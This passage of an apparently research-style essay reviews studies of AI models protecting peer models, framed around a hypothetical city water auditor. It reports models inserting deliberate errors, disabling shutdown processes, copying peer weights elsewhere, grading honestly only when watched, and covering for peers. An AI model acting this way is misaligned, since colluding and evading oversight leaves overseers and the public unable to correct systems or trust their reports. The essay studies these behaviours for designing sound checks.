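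All the tested models protected a peer in some way. They included GPT-5.2, two versions each of Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5, and the Chinese models GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Some put deliberate errors into their answers or disabled the process that would shut the peer down. Some copied the peer's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to another machine. In some runs the critic changed the scores only when it thought people were not watching, and otherwise graded accurately.

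That last result matters more to the city than how often a critic cheats. Suppose the auditor inspects the same corroded main every month and covers for the planner half the time, at random. The chance that it hides the fault twelve times in a row is 0.5^12, or about 1 in 4,000, so the engineers would almost certainly hear about the main within a year. But if the auditor covers for the planner whenever it thinks nobody is watching, it may hide the fault every month and still have a perfect record under observation.

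*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated the main tests on five of the models and also found that they resisted the shutdown of a peer. They resisted more when they had worked well with that peer before. In the city, the planner and the auditor swap jobs each month, so the two systems would build up such a history. Drexler suggests that a critic should not remember earlier reviews, which would prevent this.

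The replication added versions in which the peer was a human employee who might be fired, instead of an AI agent that might be shut down. The models did not protect one significantly more than the other, which counts against the idea that they were siding with their own kind. They may just have been reluctant to get anyone removed. However, the test was small and could have missed a real difference.

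Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) gives two explanations that fit this result. Models may have picked up human ideas about loyalty from their training text, or developers may have trained them so thoroughly to avoid harm that they treat deleting another model as a harm too. If the second explanation is right, an auditor might keep quiet about the main out of kindness, to save the planner from being replaced. To be a useful check, it would have to care more about the people who drink the water than about the planner, or follow a rule to report faults whatever happens to the planner.

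Model size may also matter. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected their peers less, though the decline was uneven. It would be good news if this pattern held for the most capable systems, but one family is weak evidence that it does.

The city could better decide where to buy its auditor if it knew whether models protect copies of themselves more than they protect another developer's models. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models like themselves, so such judges may well be more lenient towards copies. At OpenAI, two different models helped each other on the same board, but both came from one developer and may have shared much of their training.

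Critics have questioned whether the Berkeley experiments show anything about motives. AnIntent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* cites an Axios report that some blame the experiment's design, since the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that the team had never claimed that the models had a genuine motive to protect their peers. That is a fair answer as far as the city is concerned, because an auditor that hides a fault while playing a part has still hidden it. But the objection weakens any prediction about real work, where the same model might take its job more seriously or have less of a story to respond to.

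### Care, instructions and reward

The agent that refused to attack Hugging Face and the one that vetoed the email had nothing to gain by it. Their restraint must have come from care or from a rule they had learned, and it is unclear from their reasoning which. Before its veto, the second agent asked itself whether the email would go against the task, which is a question about a rule, but it then called the email unwanted contact, which shows some concern for the recipient. In either case, the motive was strong enough to make an agent hold back or veto a single step, but it did not lead any agent to tell a person what the others were doing.

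Instructing agents to check one another did not work reliably either. The AI critics at Berkeley were told to grade their peers, but some graded honestly only while they thought they were being watched.

There is somewhat better evidence that reward can lead one AI to report another. Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for exposing wrong solutions, and it exposed them even though the solver was the same model. But the solver risked only a lower score, and the two had nothing to gain together by hiding a mistake.

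None of these cases clearly separates the three motives. A better test would put agents in a safe imitation of the July incident and vary one thing at a time. Some agents would get a simple way to contact a person, some would also get an instruction to report cheating, and some would also get a reward for reporting it. Researchers could run each version with copies of one model, then with models from several developers. If copies of one model began reporting each other once they could contact a person, the lack of a way to report would mostly explain why the agents in July didn't. If they reported only for a reward, the city could still use them as auditors, but only while it controlled the reward.
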